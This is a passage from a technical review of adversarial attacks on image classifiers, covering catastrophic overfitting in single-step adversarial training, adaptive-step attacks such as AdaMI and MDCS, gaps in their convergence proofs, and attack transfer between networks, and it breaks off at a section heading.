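In adversarial training the choice of step matters far more, because the network adapts to it. Training on multi-step examples is slow. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports that training on CIFAR-10 took about 7,000 seconds with PGD examples and 2,000 seconds with FGSM examples. But partway through FGSM training, a network can suddenly lose nearly all its accuracy under multi-step attacks while still resisting FGSM, which is called catastrophic overfitting.

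In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM examples with a budget of 8. The model's accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a rerun with more frequent checkpoints, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% over 100 batches, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same batches, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

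FGSM is the best attack only when the loss is linear, and training on it rewards a network for making the loss nonlinear. Suppose that a signed step of length $s$ raises the loss by $8s - s^2$. The initial slope is 8, so the linear approximation predicts a gain of 64 at $s = 8$. The actual gain there is zero, because the loss rises by 16 until $s = 4$ and then falls back. A network trained only on steps of length 8 is never trained on the damaging image at $s = 4$, but a multi-step attack finds it.

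In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found that a collapsed network's accuracy fell sharply under FGSM steps of 2 but stayed high under steps of 6. They call this "epsilon overfitting" because the network has learnt to resist particular step lengths. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, even before the collapse, a few training examples have a lower loss after the attack than before it, which is an early sign of the problem.

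A weak multi-step attack can also fail to reveal that the network has collapsed. Pan found that accuracy under three PGD steps of length 2 rose to 86% at a point where ten steps defeated the network.

### Lp-FGSM

Mehouachi and Jabari started from the observation that FGSM training collapses with a max-norm budget but not with an L2 budget. However, their comparison changed the step size as well as the norm. On CIFAR-10, a signed step with a max-norm budget of 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, which is about 14 times their L2 budget of 32/255.

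Lp-FGSM trains on the step that maximises the linearised loss within an Lp budget, with $\varepsilon$ unchanged. In experiments, no fixed $p$ suited every dataset. CIFAR-10 training remained stable up to a $p$ of roughly 16 to 32, while CIFAR-100 training already failed at 16. Training was stable at $p = 2$ and $p = 4$, but the resulting models had only 20–40% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack.

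The exponent $k$ is tiny near the threshold. At $p = 32$, it is 0.03, so a pixel value whose gradient is 1,000 times smaller than another's still moves 80% as far. But lowering $p$ also shortens the step, because the average pixel value can move at most $\varepsilon d^{-1/p}$. On CIFAR images, that is 78% of $\varepsilon$ at $p = 32$, 61% at $p = 16$ and only 13% at $p = 4$. Poor robustness at low $p$ is therefore unsurprising, since the training examples barely move.

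The adaptive version chooses $p$ separately for each image. It starts from $\cos\theta$, the cosine between the gradient and its sign, which is low when a few coordinates hold most of the gradient. Mehouachi and Jabari saw this cosine drop sharply when training collapsed, and they think that the collapse comes from concentrated gradients combined with a max-norm step. Their rule picks the exponent that should shrink the angle $\theta$ by a fraction $\beta$:

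$$k = \frac{1}{\Delta H}\left(\frac{\cos((1-\beta)\theta)}{\cos\theta} - 1\right).$$

The entropy gap $\Delta H$ measures how unequal the gradient sizes are. It equals the average of $\ln|g_i|$ weighted by $|g_i|$, minus the unweighted average of $\ln|g_i|$. For a gradient with normally distributed entries, $\Delta H$ is $\ln 2$, and the recommended range of $\beta$, from 0.01 to 0.1, gives $p$ between about 143 and 16. At these values the step is close to FGSM. It moves further from FGSM as the gradient becomes concentrated in fewer entries.

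On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the method avoided collapse at every budget tested. N-FGSM, listed in the table below, keeps the signed step but starts from a noisier image and does not clip the result to the budget.

| Budget | FGSM, AutoAttack | N-FGSM, AutoAttack | Lp-FGSM, AutoAttack | N-FGSM, 50-step PGD | Lp-FGSM, 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.58% | 59.81% | 62.12% | 69.10% | 69.62% |
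| 8 | 0.00% | 41.65% | 42.43% | 49.51% | 51.31% |
| 12 | 0.00% | 30.17% | 32.13% | 36.82% | 41.09% |
| 16 | 0.00% | 22.50% | 25.89% | 25.11% | 37.16% |

At a budget of 16, Lp-FGSM leads N-FGSM by 12 points under PGD but by only 3.4 under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. Much of its lead therefore depends on testing with the weaker attack. For FGSM with a random start at a budget of 8, the reported accuracy is 0.00% under PGD and 35.77% under the stronger AutoAttack, so the two figures can't both describe the same networks.

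On ImageNet with a budget of 6, Lp-FGSM kept 19.79% accuracy under PGD, against 17.12% for N-FGSM and 0.08% for FGSM. The N-FGSM and FGSM figures came from an earlier study.

Mehouachi and Jabari also ran Lp-FGSM under the protocol of Pan and Yao, which trains every method on the same ResNet-18. The protocol keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which is why FGSM training scores well above zero. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.28% for FGSM, 46.77% for Lp-FGSM and 47.77% for N-FGSM. Lp-FGSM took only 2% longer to train than FGSM. On CIFAR-100, however, Lp-FGSM with the same $\beta$ of 0.04 collapsed late in training, after the selected checkpoint.

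The most useful test added a random start and a penalty on differences between the network's outputs before and after the attack. With the Lp step, this setup reached 49.62% on CIFAR-10 and did not collapse in any of three runs. One of the three runs with the plain FGSM step collapsed, but the other two did almost as well, reaching 49.34%. Three runs of each are too few to show that the exponent prevented collapse.

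### Sign, step length or curvature

Taking the gradient's sign does not by itself cause the collapse. PGD training also takes signed steps, but shorter ones, and with weight averaging it reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack in Pan and Yao's tests.

Single-step training can match that with signed steps. Pan used full-length signed steps from a random start and penalised differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Half of the runs on CIFAR-10 still collapsed. Pan then added a reset that returned the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under PGD dropped. With the reset, no run collapsed permanently, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. The reset did not fix plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights.

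Step length has stronger evidence against it. For a loss that is quadratic along the signed direction, the best length after trying a step of $\alpha$ is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - \mathrm{sign}(g)^\top g' / \|g\|_1},$$

where $g'$ is the gradient at the end of the trial step. In the example above, the slope goes from 8 to −8, the fraction is −1, and the formula gives $8/2 = 4$, the top of the curve. Teymourian and colleagues built their training method, SORA, on this formula. They estimate the fraction from earlier batches, put a fixed constant in place of the numerator, and give each pixel value a random length between zero and the result. The direction is still the sign.

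On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM training ended at 1.90%. Removing SORA's length rule cut its accuracy under 10-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random lengths lowered it by only 0.2 points. But on CIFAR-10, the rule gave the longest allowed step in all but a few early batches. Shorter steps therefore can't explain SORA's success on that dataset, and the remaining possible explanations are its random start and varied lengths.

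The failure happens through curvature of the loss, which appears before accuracy falls. Teymourian and colleagues tracked the cosine between the gradients at the start and end of the training step. It began to drop around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged. GradAlign, which keeps FGSM but penalises gradients that change direction between nearby points, reached 47.99% in Pan and Yao's benchmark and required 2.8 times as much computation as FGSM training.

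But training on an attack changes the curvature of the network's loss, so curvature and step length are hard to separate as causes. A long step of fixed size can skip over a rise and fall in the loss, and the signed step is the longest the box allows. Lp-FGSM shortens the step as well as making its components less equal in size. None of these studies tested training on signed steps shortened to the same average length, which would show whether the exponent has any effect beyond that of a smaller $\alpha$.

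Pan's measurements may explain why training alone doesn't reverse the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but eliminated 69–77% of the accuracy under PGD.

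## Attacks built on AdaGrad and Adam

Some attacks replace the sign of the gradient with a term computed from past gradients, which gives each pixel value its own step length. Published attacks of this kind differ mainly in what information about past gradients they store. For each attack in the table, the change to a pixel value is the numerator divided by the divisor, times a step size.

| Attack | Numerator | Divisor |
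|---|---|---|
| Adam | Running average of gradients | Root of the running average of squared gradients |
| AdaBelief | Running average of gradients | Root of the running average of squared differences between each gradient and that average |
| AdaI-FGM | Current gradient | Root of the average of squared gradients |
| AdaMSI-FGM | Current gradient, with momentum added separately | Root of the average of squared gradients |
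| AdaMI | MI-FGSM's momentum | Root of the running average of squared momentum |
| MDCS-MI | MI-FGSM's momentum | Largest size the momentum has reached so far |

In a ten-step test on ResNet-34 by Tao and colleagues (2025), AdaMI used only about 4% more graphics memory than MI-FGSM and took 23.8 seconds, compared with 20.9 for MI-FGSM.

### Adam and AdaBelief

Carlini and Wagner ran Adam on the pixel values in their white-box attack, as did Uesato and colleagues in theirs. Tao and colleagues (2023) cite a 2022 transfer attack by Junhua Zou and others that uses a variant of Adam, and a 2021 transfer attack by Bo Yang and others that uses AdaBelief. Tao and colleagues contrast both with their own attacks, which they derived from the link between signs and step sizes.

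AdaBelief changes one term in Adam. With $m_t$ for the running average of gradients, it replaces the squared gradient in the divisor with a squared surprise:

$$s_t = \beta_2 s_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)(g_t - m_t)^2 .$$

A pixel value whose gradient stays close to its average therefore takes longer steps. With the usual settings of 0.9 and 0.999 and a constant gradient, the first step is 1.11 times the step size and the tenth is about 1.63 times, whereas Adam's steps would all equal the step size. AdaBelief also differs from Adam in the memoryless limit. If $\beta_1$ is zero, $m_t$ equals $g_t$, so their difference is zero and only the stabilising constant remains in the divisor. The update is then a raw gradient step, so the identity that turns Adam into a signed attack does not carry over.

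### AdaI-FGM

AdaI-FGM, from Tao and colleagues (2023), is AdaGrad or RMSProp applied to the image:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt t}\, \frac{g_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \delta/\sqrt t}\Big).$$

One version sets $v_t$ to the plain average of all squared gradients so far, which gives AdaGrad. Another uses a running average of them with $\beta = 0.999$, starting at zero and without bias correction. Adding a fraction $\mu$ of the previous movement, $\mu(x_t - x_{t-1})$, gives AdaMI-FGM, which is a different method from the later AdaMI.

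The steps in the tests were much longer than those of I-FGSM. The budget was 16, or about 0.063 if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and 0.125 if they run from −1 to 1. The AdaGrad version used $\alpha = 2^{-4}$, so its first step covered nearly all of the budget on the first scale or half of it on the second, compared with a tenth for I-FGSM. The running-average version used $\alpha = 2^{-7}$, but the missing bias correction makes its first step about 32 times longer, or about 0.25. This exceeds the budget on either scale, so clipping makes the first step the same as FGSM's, except for pixel values with a gradient of around $3 \times 10^{-5}$ or less, where the stabilising constant matters. Any gain over I-FGSM could therefore come from longer early steps as well as from the memory.

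A third version divides the whole gradient by the average L1 norm of the gradients so far, with $\alpha = 2^{-5}$. This scales the gradient by the same factor at every pixel value, so each step follows the raw gradient and only the step length is adjusted. The formula as printed cannot have produced the published results. The L1 norm sums over the 268,203 values in a 299 by 299 colour image, so ten steps would move the average value by less than a thousandth of one pixel level, yet the attack fooled the network it was built on at least 98.7% of the time. The code probably divides by the mean absolute gradient instead of the sum, which would give steps of a sensible size. The two conventions are easy to confuse because the choice makes no difference in MI-FGSM.

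### AdaMSI-FGM

Proofs for momentum methods disagree about how the momentum parameter should change. Long and colleagues point out that some require it to fall towards 0 and others require it to rise towards 1, while engineers usually keep it constant. Their attack, AdaMSI-FGM, sets it from the gradients:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha_t \frac{g_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \xi_t} + \mu_t (x_t - x_{t-1})\Big),$$

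$$\mu_t = \frac{s_{t-1}}{s_t + 1}, \qquad s_t = \lambda^{t/2}\, \|g_t\|_1, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1 .$$

Here $\xi_t$ is a tiny stabilising constant. In the tests, $v_t$ was the plain average of squared gradients, as in AdaGrad.

The odd-looking fraction has a purpose. Define a second point that lies ahead of the image in its direction of travel, $z_t = x_t + s_{t-1}(x_t - x_{t-1})$. If $\alpha_t = \alpha/((s_t+1)\sqrt t)$ and no clipping occurs, the momentum terms cancel and

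$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt t}\, \frac{g_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \xi_t} .$$

So $z_t$ takes ordinary AdaGrad steps, which makes the method much easier to analyse. As $s_t$ shrinks, $z_t$ and $x_t$ come together.

The cancellation requires the factor $s_t + 1$ in the step size, but the tests used a constant $\alpha_t$ of one fortieth of the budget. With a constant gradient and no momentum, ten such steps would cover only a quarter of the budget, so the momentum has to supply much of the movement. This contribution depends on the size of the gradient. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, as in the tests, and a constant gradient, an L1 norm of 1 makes the momentum parameter fall from 0.48 at the second step to 0.09 at the tenth, and a pixel value moves by a third of the budget in total. If the norm is 100, the parameter starts at 1.27 and stays above 1, so each step is longer than the last and the pixel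 value reaches the edge of the box at the seventh step.

AdaMSI-FGM removes the gradient's scale through its divisor, then brings it back through its momentum parameter. Multiplying the loss by 100 would therefore change the attack completely, although it would not affect a signed attack or AdaGrad. Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 would also change AdaMSI-FGM, because it makes every gradient 255 times smaller.

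### AdaMI

AdaMI, from Tao and colleagues (2025), starts from MI-FGSM and puts memory into the divisor of the momentum:

$$m_t = \mu_t m_{t-1} + \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_1}, \qquad v_t = \beta v_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, m_t^2, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha_t \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t + \delta}}\Big).$$

Adam averages the squared gradients instead, an option the paper also tests, as AdaMI-G. Of the two, only squaring the momentum gives $\mathrm{sign}(m_t)$ when $\beta = 0$.

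Another reason to prefer AdaMI, not mentioned in the paper, is that its step size does not depend on the scale of the loss. AdaMI divides one normalised quantity by another, so doubling the loss leaves the step unchanged. AdaMI-G, as printed, divides normalised momentum by unnormalised gradients, so doubling the loss halves every step. Unless the code corrects for this, a comparison of the two methods also reflects their different step lengths.

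The same paper suggests another variant of the PGD attack, in which $v_t$ averages the absolute gradients instead of their squares. If the update still divides by $\sqrt{v_t}$, the memoryless limit is $g_i/\sqrt{|g_i|}$, which is the power-family step with $k = 0.5$, not the signed step.

AdaMI's running average starts at zero and has no bias correction. After one step, $v_1 = (1-\beta)m_1^2$, so the first step has length

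$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1-\beta}} .$$

The algorithm then shrinks the step size as $\alpha_t = \alpha/\sqrt t$. The table shows the combined effect, in units of $\alpha$, for a pixel value whose momentum stays constant. In the tests, $\alpha$ was a tenth of the budget, so a total of 10 just reaches the edge of the box.

| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Total of ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
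| MI-FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| AdaMI, β = 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 5.0 |
| AdaMI, β = 0.9 | 3.16 | 1.62 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 9.9 |
| AdaMI, β = 0.99 | 10 | 5.01 | 2.02 | 1.02 | 29.5 |

The paper states that AdaMI becomes MI-FGSM when $\beta = 0$, but this holds only for the step's direction, not its length. With $\beta = 0$ and the shrinking step size, no pixel value could move more than half the budget in ten steps. With $\beta = 0.99$, the first step uses the whole budget, so it is the same as FGSM.

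Tao and colleagues chose $\beta$ by a grid search, weighing transfer against image quality. Because $\beta$ sets both the size of the first step and the length of the memory, the search also tuned the step size. Bias correction would have separated the two effects.

### MDCS

Tao and colleagues (2026) blame the instability of signed attacks on effective step sizes that rise and fall without any pattern. They plotted the effective step size of one randomly chosen pixel value and found such fluctuations in both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. Their remedy, monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise step sizes (MDCS), never lets a multiplier grow. Applied to MI-FGSM, with the same momentum $m_t$ as in AdaMI, it gives

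$$d_{t,i} = \min\Big(\frac{1}{|m_{t,i}|},\; d_{t-1,i}\Big), \qquad d_{0,i} = 1, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha_t\, d_t\, m_t\big).$$

This would be MI-FGSM without the comparison to $d_{t-1,i}$, which in effect divides each pixel value's momentum by the largest size that momentum has reached so far, or by 1 if it has never exceeded 1. AMSGrad similarly uses the largest value so far of Adam's average of squared gradients.

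If the momentum of one pixel value is 0.5, 2, 3 and 1.5 in successive steps, MDCS-MI moves it by 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.5 times the step size, while MI-FGSM moves it by the full step size every time. MDCS-MI moves a pixel value less when its momentum weakens, which usually happens when recent gradients disagree with earlier ones. GRA, an earlier attack that the paper cites, has the same purpose but keeps the sign and shortens the step when signs fluctuate.

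In the algorithm as printed, however, the cap rarely takes effect, because each normalised gradient has an L1 norm of only 1, spread over 150,528 values for a 224 by 224 colour image. For all but a handful of pixel values, the update is therefore $x_t + \alpha_t m_t$, a raw step along the momentum. The proof in the published supplement has the same starting value and normalisation.

Such steps would be far too short to work. The tests used $\alpha_t = \gamma\varepsilon/T$ with $\gamma$ between 2 and 4. Even with $\gamma = 4$ and gradients that never cancel, ten steps would move the average pixel value by about 0.002 levels with a budget of 16. Rounding to whole levels would erase nearly all of that change, yet the published attack fooled ResNet-50 on every test image. The code must therefore scale the momentum or the steps differently.

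Dividing by the mean absolute gradient, as AdaI-FGM's third version seems to do, would explain the results. The entries of a normalised gradient would then average 1 in absolute value. With the cap, pixel values with above-average gradients would move by the full $\alpha_t$ at the first step, and the rest would move in proportion to their gradients. If the gradients followed a normal distribution, about 42% of pixel values would take a full step. A pixel value with steady gradients would reach a new maximum at every step, so it would keep taking full signed steps, two to four times as long as those of MI-FGSM. MDCS-MI would then differ from MI-FGSM in both its step length and its multipliers, so a fair test of the multipliers would require running MI-FGSM with the longer steps too.

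### What the theorems require

All four methods come with convergence theorems for a concave loss with bounded gradients. In their strongest form, the theorems say that the averaged image $\bar x_T = \frac1T\sum_t x_t$ satisfies

$$J(x^*) - J(\bar x_T) \;\le\; O\Big(\frac1T \sum_{i=1}^d \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{t=1}^T g_{t,i}^2}\Big),$$

where $x^*$ is the best image in the box. In the worst case the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, and it is smaller when most gradients are close to zero. For AdaMI, momentum takes the place of the gradients inside the sum. The MDCS theorem gives only the $1/\sqrt T$ rate. Long and colleagues bound the regret, which is the total shortfall in loss over all steps, and dividing it by $T$ gives the same kind of result.

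| Method | Step size in the theorem | Step size in the tests | Momentum in the theorem | Momentum in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaMI-FGM | Constant, C/√T | Constant in the text, α/√t in the algorithm | Any constant below 1 | 0.07 |
| AdaMSI-FGM | α/((s + 1)√t) | Constant, ε/40 | Adaptive, λ below 1 | Adaptive, λ = 0.6 |
| AdaMI | α/√t | α = ε/10 | μλ^(t−1) | λ = 0.999 |
| MDCS-MI | γ/√t | Constant, γε/T | βλ^(t−1) | β = λ = 0.999 |

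AdaI-FGM is AdaMI-FGM with the momentum set to zero, so the same theorem covers it. The theorem also requires the averaging parameter to be $\beta_t = 1 - c/t$ for a constant $c$ of at most 1. The plain average meets this condition, but the fixed value of 0.999 does not.

The AdaMI-FGM theorem allows a constant step size within a run, but it must be set in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, so longer runs need smaller steps. In the MDCS tests, the step size shrinks as $1/T$, which is faster than the proof allows. The momentum parameter in these tests barely decays, from 0.999 to 0.990 by the tenth step. This slow decay also weakens the guarantees, because the bounds contain the factor $1/(1-\lambda)^2$, which is 6.25 for AdaMSI-FGM's $\lambda$ of 0.6 but a million for 0.999. Long and colleagues warn against values of $\lambda$ close to 1 for this reason.

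The averaged image is the clearest departure from practice, since every one of these attacks returns the last image. If a pixel value moves to the edge of the box in ten equal steps, its average position is 55% of the way there, so averaging would leave almost half the budget unused. Tao and colleagues (2023) cite an earlier proof that AdaMI-FGM's last image also converges at the $1/\sqrt t$ rate if the step size varies over time. But Long and colleagues cite a result that, with Adam's form of momentum, the last iterate converges more slowly than the best possible rate for any constant momentum parameter.

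Ten steps are also too few for some of the bounds to be informative. For a concave loss, the gap between any image in the box and the best one is at most $2\varepsilon G$, where $G$ is the largest L1 norm of the gradient, so an attack achieves this bound without taking any steps. The appendix on AdaMI derives an explicit bound for a simplified version that omits the divisor. With the tested step size, ten steps and a 224 by 224 image, the first of the bound's three terms is already about 480,000 times larger than $2\varepsilon G$. Even with the best possible step size, the bound only drops below $2\varepsilon G$ after more than 600,000 steps. Much of this looseness comes from allowing the L2 norm of the normalised gradient to be as large as 1, when it is about 0.003 for an evenly spread gradient.

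### Gaps in the proofs

Some of the errors in these papers are harmless. Long and colleagues assume that the current image and the best one differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in each pixel value. Both images can be $\varepsilon$ from the original in opposite directions, so the limit should be $2\varepsilon$. Correcting this changes the constants but not the rate. The final bound for MDCS omits a factor of $1/T$ from one term. As printed, the bound would never fall to zero, but the preceding lines of the proof supply the missing factor.

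The gap in AdaMI's theorem is more serious. The appendix proves only the simplified version and cites earlier work on RMSProp to argue that the divisor adds no difficulty. But the standard argument requires that the effective step size $\alpha/\sqrt{t\,v_t}$ never grow. With a fixed $\beta$, this is guaranteed only while $t \le 1/(1-\beta)$. After that, a run of small values can shrink $v_t$ faster than $t$ increases. The AdaMI theorem lacks the condition that rules this out in Long and colleagues' theorem.

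The creased valley from the discussion of signed descent shows that the condition matters. The AdaMI theorem allows $\beta = 0$, which makes every step signed, apart from a stabilising constant of $10^{-20}$. Suppose that $c = 0.4$, the start is $(1.5, 0.5)$ and the momentum parameter is at most 0.1. The normalised gradient is $(0.7, -0.3)$ on one side of the crease and $(-0.3, 0.7)$ on the other, and momentum this weak never changes these signs. As before, the two coordinates move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the loss never falls below 0.8, even if the points are averaged. Only the stabilising constant could eventually change the sum of the coordinates, and that would take an enormous number of steps.

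In a ten-step attack, this problem can arise only if $\beta$ is below 0.9. MDCS avoids it because its multipliers are defined so that they cannot grow. If the code does divide by the mean absolute gradient, the MDCS proof still works, but with much larger constants.

### Is the loss concave inside the box?

All these theorems assume a concave loss. Tao and colleagues (2025) defend the assumption on the grounds that a successful adversarial example has a higher loss than the original image and that the box is small. Tao and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument and call the assumption mild.

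An attack can raise the loss whether the loss is convex or concave along the way. In logistic regression, for example, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a linear score in favour of the correct class, and it is convex in the image everywhere. Suppose an attack lowers $z$ from 10 to −2, which changes the predicted class. If the loss were concave, its initial slope would limit the increase to 0.0005. The actual increase is 2.1, about 3,900 times as much. Carlini and Wagner's measurements of growing gradients suggest that confident deep networks behave similarly. An attack on such a network could not succeed if the loss were concave from the start, because the first gradient is too small.

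Using a small box does not make the argument valid. Any smooth loss is close to linear in a small enough region, and a linear function is technically concave. But FGSM maximises a linear loss over the box in a single step, so there would be no convergence problem to solve. The boxes in these tests are also not that small. As described earlier, an FGSM step can cross many linear pieces of a ReLU network, and the cross-entropy loss is convex within each piece.

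Concavity is more plausible late in an attack, near a local maximum inside the box, where the loss has to curve downwards. The theorems may describe that final stage reasonably well. Tao and colleagues (2025) also compare their analysis to the convex theory behind RMSProp and Adam, and hope it will offer hints for choosing parameters, which is a fairer claim for the theorems than a guarantee of convergence.

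## What the choice of optimiser does to transfer between models

Adding momentum to a signed attack roughly doubles its transfer rate, and replacing the sign with adaptive multipliers adds only a few more percentage points. Augmentation, which computes gradients on randomly altered copies of the image, can raise the rate far more than either change.

Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Tao and colleagues (2026) built adversarial examples on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, and Tao and colleagues (2025) built theirs on ResNet-34 with a budget of 8/255. Both used 1,000 images and ten steps for the main attacks. The last column averages the rates across all the target networks in each study's main comparison, six in the first and seven in the second.

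| Surrogate and budget | Attack | Fooled Inception v3 | Average over targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 16/255 | AutoAttack | 13.9% | 16.8% |
| | I-FGSM | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| | MI-FGSM | 36.3% | 35.2% |
| | MDCS-MI | 41.3% | 39.4% |
| | OPS | 98.2% | 95.6% |
| | OPS with MDCS | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| ResNet-34, 8/255 | PGD attack | 20.5% | 13.0% |
| | I-FGSM | 20.6% | 13.9% |
| | AutoAttack | 20.7% | 12.8% |
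| | Auto-PGD | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| | AdaGrad | 21.4% | 14.8% |
| | MI-FGSM | 36.8% | 27.0% |
| | AdaMI | 38.4% | 28.9% |

The absolute rates are not comparable between the two studies. MI-FGSM fooled Inception v3 about equally often in both, although one study's budget was twice the other's.

### Momentum, augmentation and adaptive steps

On ResNet-50, momentum raised the average transfer rate by 14.8 points and MDCS raised it by another 4.2. On ResNet-34, momentum added 13.1 points and AdaMI added another 1.9. Without momentum, replacing the sign with AdaGrad's multipliers added 1.0 point.

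OPS beat MI-FGSM by 60 points, but it needs much more computation because at each step it averages the gradients of many copies of the image, each with its own random perturbation and transformation. The 2025 study timed NCS, a similar attack that samples gradients around the image, at 288 seconds, compared with 21 for MI-FGSM.

DI is a fairer test of augmentation because it needs only one gradient per step, computed on a randomly resized and padded copy of the image. From ResNet-34 to Inception v3, DI without momentum reached 35.6%, almost the same as momentum without DI. The two together reached 54.9%, so their gains nearly add up. Replacing MI-FGSM with AdaMI raised that to 58.5%. With two other augmentation methods, SI and Admix, AdaMI did no better than MI-FGSM on this target.

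The gains from adaptive steps also depend on the surrogate. AdaMI's average lead over MI-FGSM ranged from 0.4 points with a Swin transformer as the surrogate to 3.8 with Inception v3. For MDCS, the lead was 1.6 points with VGG-16 as the surrogate and 4.6 with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Tao and colleagues (2026) also added MDCS to MEF, an attack that searches for flat maxima of the loss. This reduced the transfer rate from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 from 65.3% to 58.7%, and the average over all six targets fell slightly.

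AdaMI's largest gain was on Chinese traffic signs, where examples built on ResNet-34 fooled VGG-16 32.3% of the time, against 23.9% for MI-FGSM. Against ResNet-101, the gain was 1.3 points. When the attacker used three Inception-type networks at once as surrogates, AdaMI fooled ResNet-101 32.5% of the time and MI-FGSM 32.2%. Tao and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the improvement is marginal in some cases, and point out that AdaMI is designed to solve the optimisation problem, while transfer also depends on other factors, such as the choice of loss.

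Long and colleagues tested AdaMSI-FGM on eight networks with a budget of 4/255, and its transfer rate was on average 9.1 points above that of the PGD attack. But AdaMSI-FGM also uses momentum, which PGD lacks, so this comparison can't separate the effect of momentum from that of adaptive steps. The transfer rates are also surprisingly high for such a small budget. For instance, PGD examples built on ResNet-34 fooled ShuffleNet 50.6% of the time. Ordinary errors probably account for much of that figure, because the 500 images were a random sample and ShuffleNet misclassifies roughly 40% of ImageNet images without any attack.

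Long and colleagues also compared AdaMSI-FGM with MI-FGSM on Inception and ResNet models. Against normally trained targets, AdaMSI-FGM did better on six of 12 pairs, worse on five and equally well on one, and its average success rate was 0.7 points lower. Against adversarially trained targets, it did better on all 12 pairs, by an average of 2.2 points. The paper gives 4/255 as the budget throughout, but MI-FGSM's success rates in this test almost match those that Tao and colleagues (2023) measured with a budget of 16, so the test probably used 16.

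### Why more steps can reduce transfer

I-FGSM's transfer rate from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 fell from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with 20. Tao and colleagues (2026) think the attack overshoots or oscillates around the best image when its step size does not decay.

The overshooting explanation has a problem, because I-FGSM uses steps of $\varepsilon/T$, so a longer run has shorter steps. The two-step attack moved each pixel value by 8 levels per step, and the 20-step attack moved it by 0.8. If overshooting were the main cause, the 20-step attack should have been affected least.

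Overfitting to the surrogate is more consistent with the results. The ten-step attack already fooled ResNet-50 almost every time, so the optimisation was not failing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*, ran I-FGSM on ResNet-18 with one to five steps. Two steps were enough to fool ResNet-18 every time, yet a single step transferred better than four or five. They suggest that gradients close to the original image are more alike across networks than those further away. Once the surrogate is fooled, extra steps mostly exploit details that other networks may not share.

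Tao and colleagues (2023) concluded that solving the optimisation problem more accurately does not imply better transfer. In their experiments, AdaMI-FGM raised the surrogate's loss faster than MI-FGSM did but did not transfer better overall. Tao and colleagues (2026) plotted the losses on the surrogate and the target, and reported overfitting with both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM.

Auto-PGD, the main component of AutoAttack, shortens its steps when progress stalls. If steps that don't decay were the main problem, Auto-PGD should transfer better than I-FGSM. Instead, it was 0.7 points worse on average in the ResNet-34 tests, and AutoAttack was 3.5 points worse in the ResNet-50 tests. AutoAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.5% of images but Inception v3 on only 13.9%, as one would expect from an attack that fits its surrogate very closely.

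AutoAttack's stopping rule explains little of the low figure. The package runs its attacks in turn, and later ones work only on images where the earlier ones failed. However, Auto-PGD alone fooled ResNet-34 on 99.6% of images and transferred almost exactly as well as the full package.

If AutoAttack stopped updating each image as soon as the surrogate misclassified it, that should have raised its transfer rate, not lowered it. Stopping early can leave an example that only just crosses the decision boundary, but Auto-PGD's first steps are long enough to cross the box. An attack that stopped after one or two of these steps would return something close to an FGSM example, and the signed attacks that transfer well are the ones with very few steps. Neither study reports whether its version stopped early.

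A third explanation, which these studies do not test, is that longer runs may produce smaller perturbations, which should transfer less. With $T$ steps of $\varepsilon/T$, a pixel reaches the edge of the box only if its gradient sign never changes. If the signs were random and independent, the root-mean-square change would be $\varepsilon/\sqrt{T}$, which is $0.71\varepsilon$ for two steps and $0.22\varepsilon$ for 20. Real gradients are not that erratic, so any shrinkage would be smaller. Auto-PGD takes long early steps and still transfers poorly, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

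Transfer does not always fall as the number of steps increases. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, varied the number of steps from 1 to 20 for seven attacks, with VGG-16 as the surrogate. I-FGSM transferred less well with more steps, but VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using 20 nearby images, kept improving. Sampling nearby images may remove some of the detail specific to the surrogate, so this result is also consistent with overfitting to the surrogate.

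Another test changes how the attack combines its gradients. It runs I-FGSM as usual but also moves a second copy of the image, the "dual example", by the sign of the average of all gradients so far. With equal steps, the dual example transferred 48.9% of the time and ordinary I-FGSM 36.1%. Both use gradients from the path of ordinary I-FGSM, so the path alone cannot explain why I-FGSM transfers less often. The average keeps the influence of the early gradients, which should reduce overfitting. It also changes sign less often, which makes the perturbation larger, so the test does not distinguish between the two explanations.

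### How much comes from longer steps

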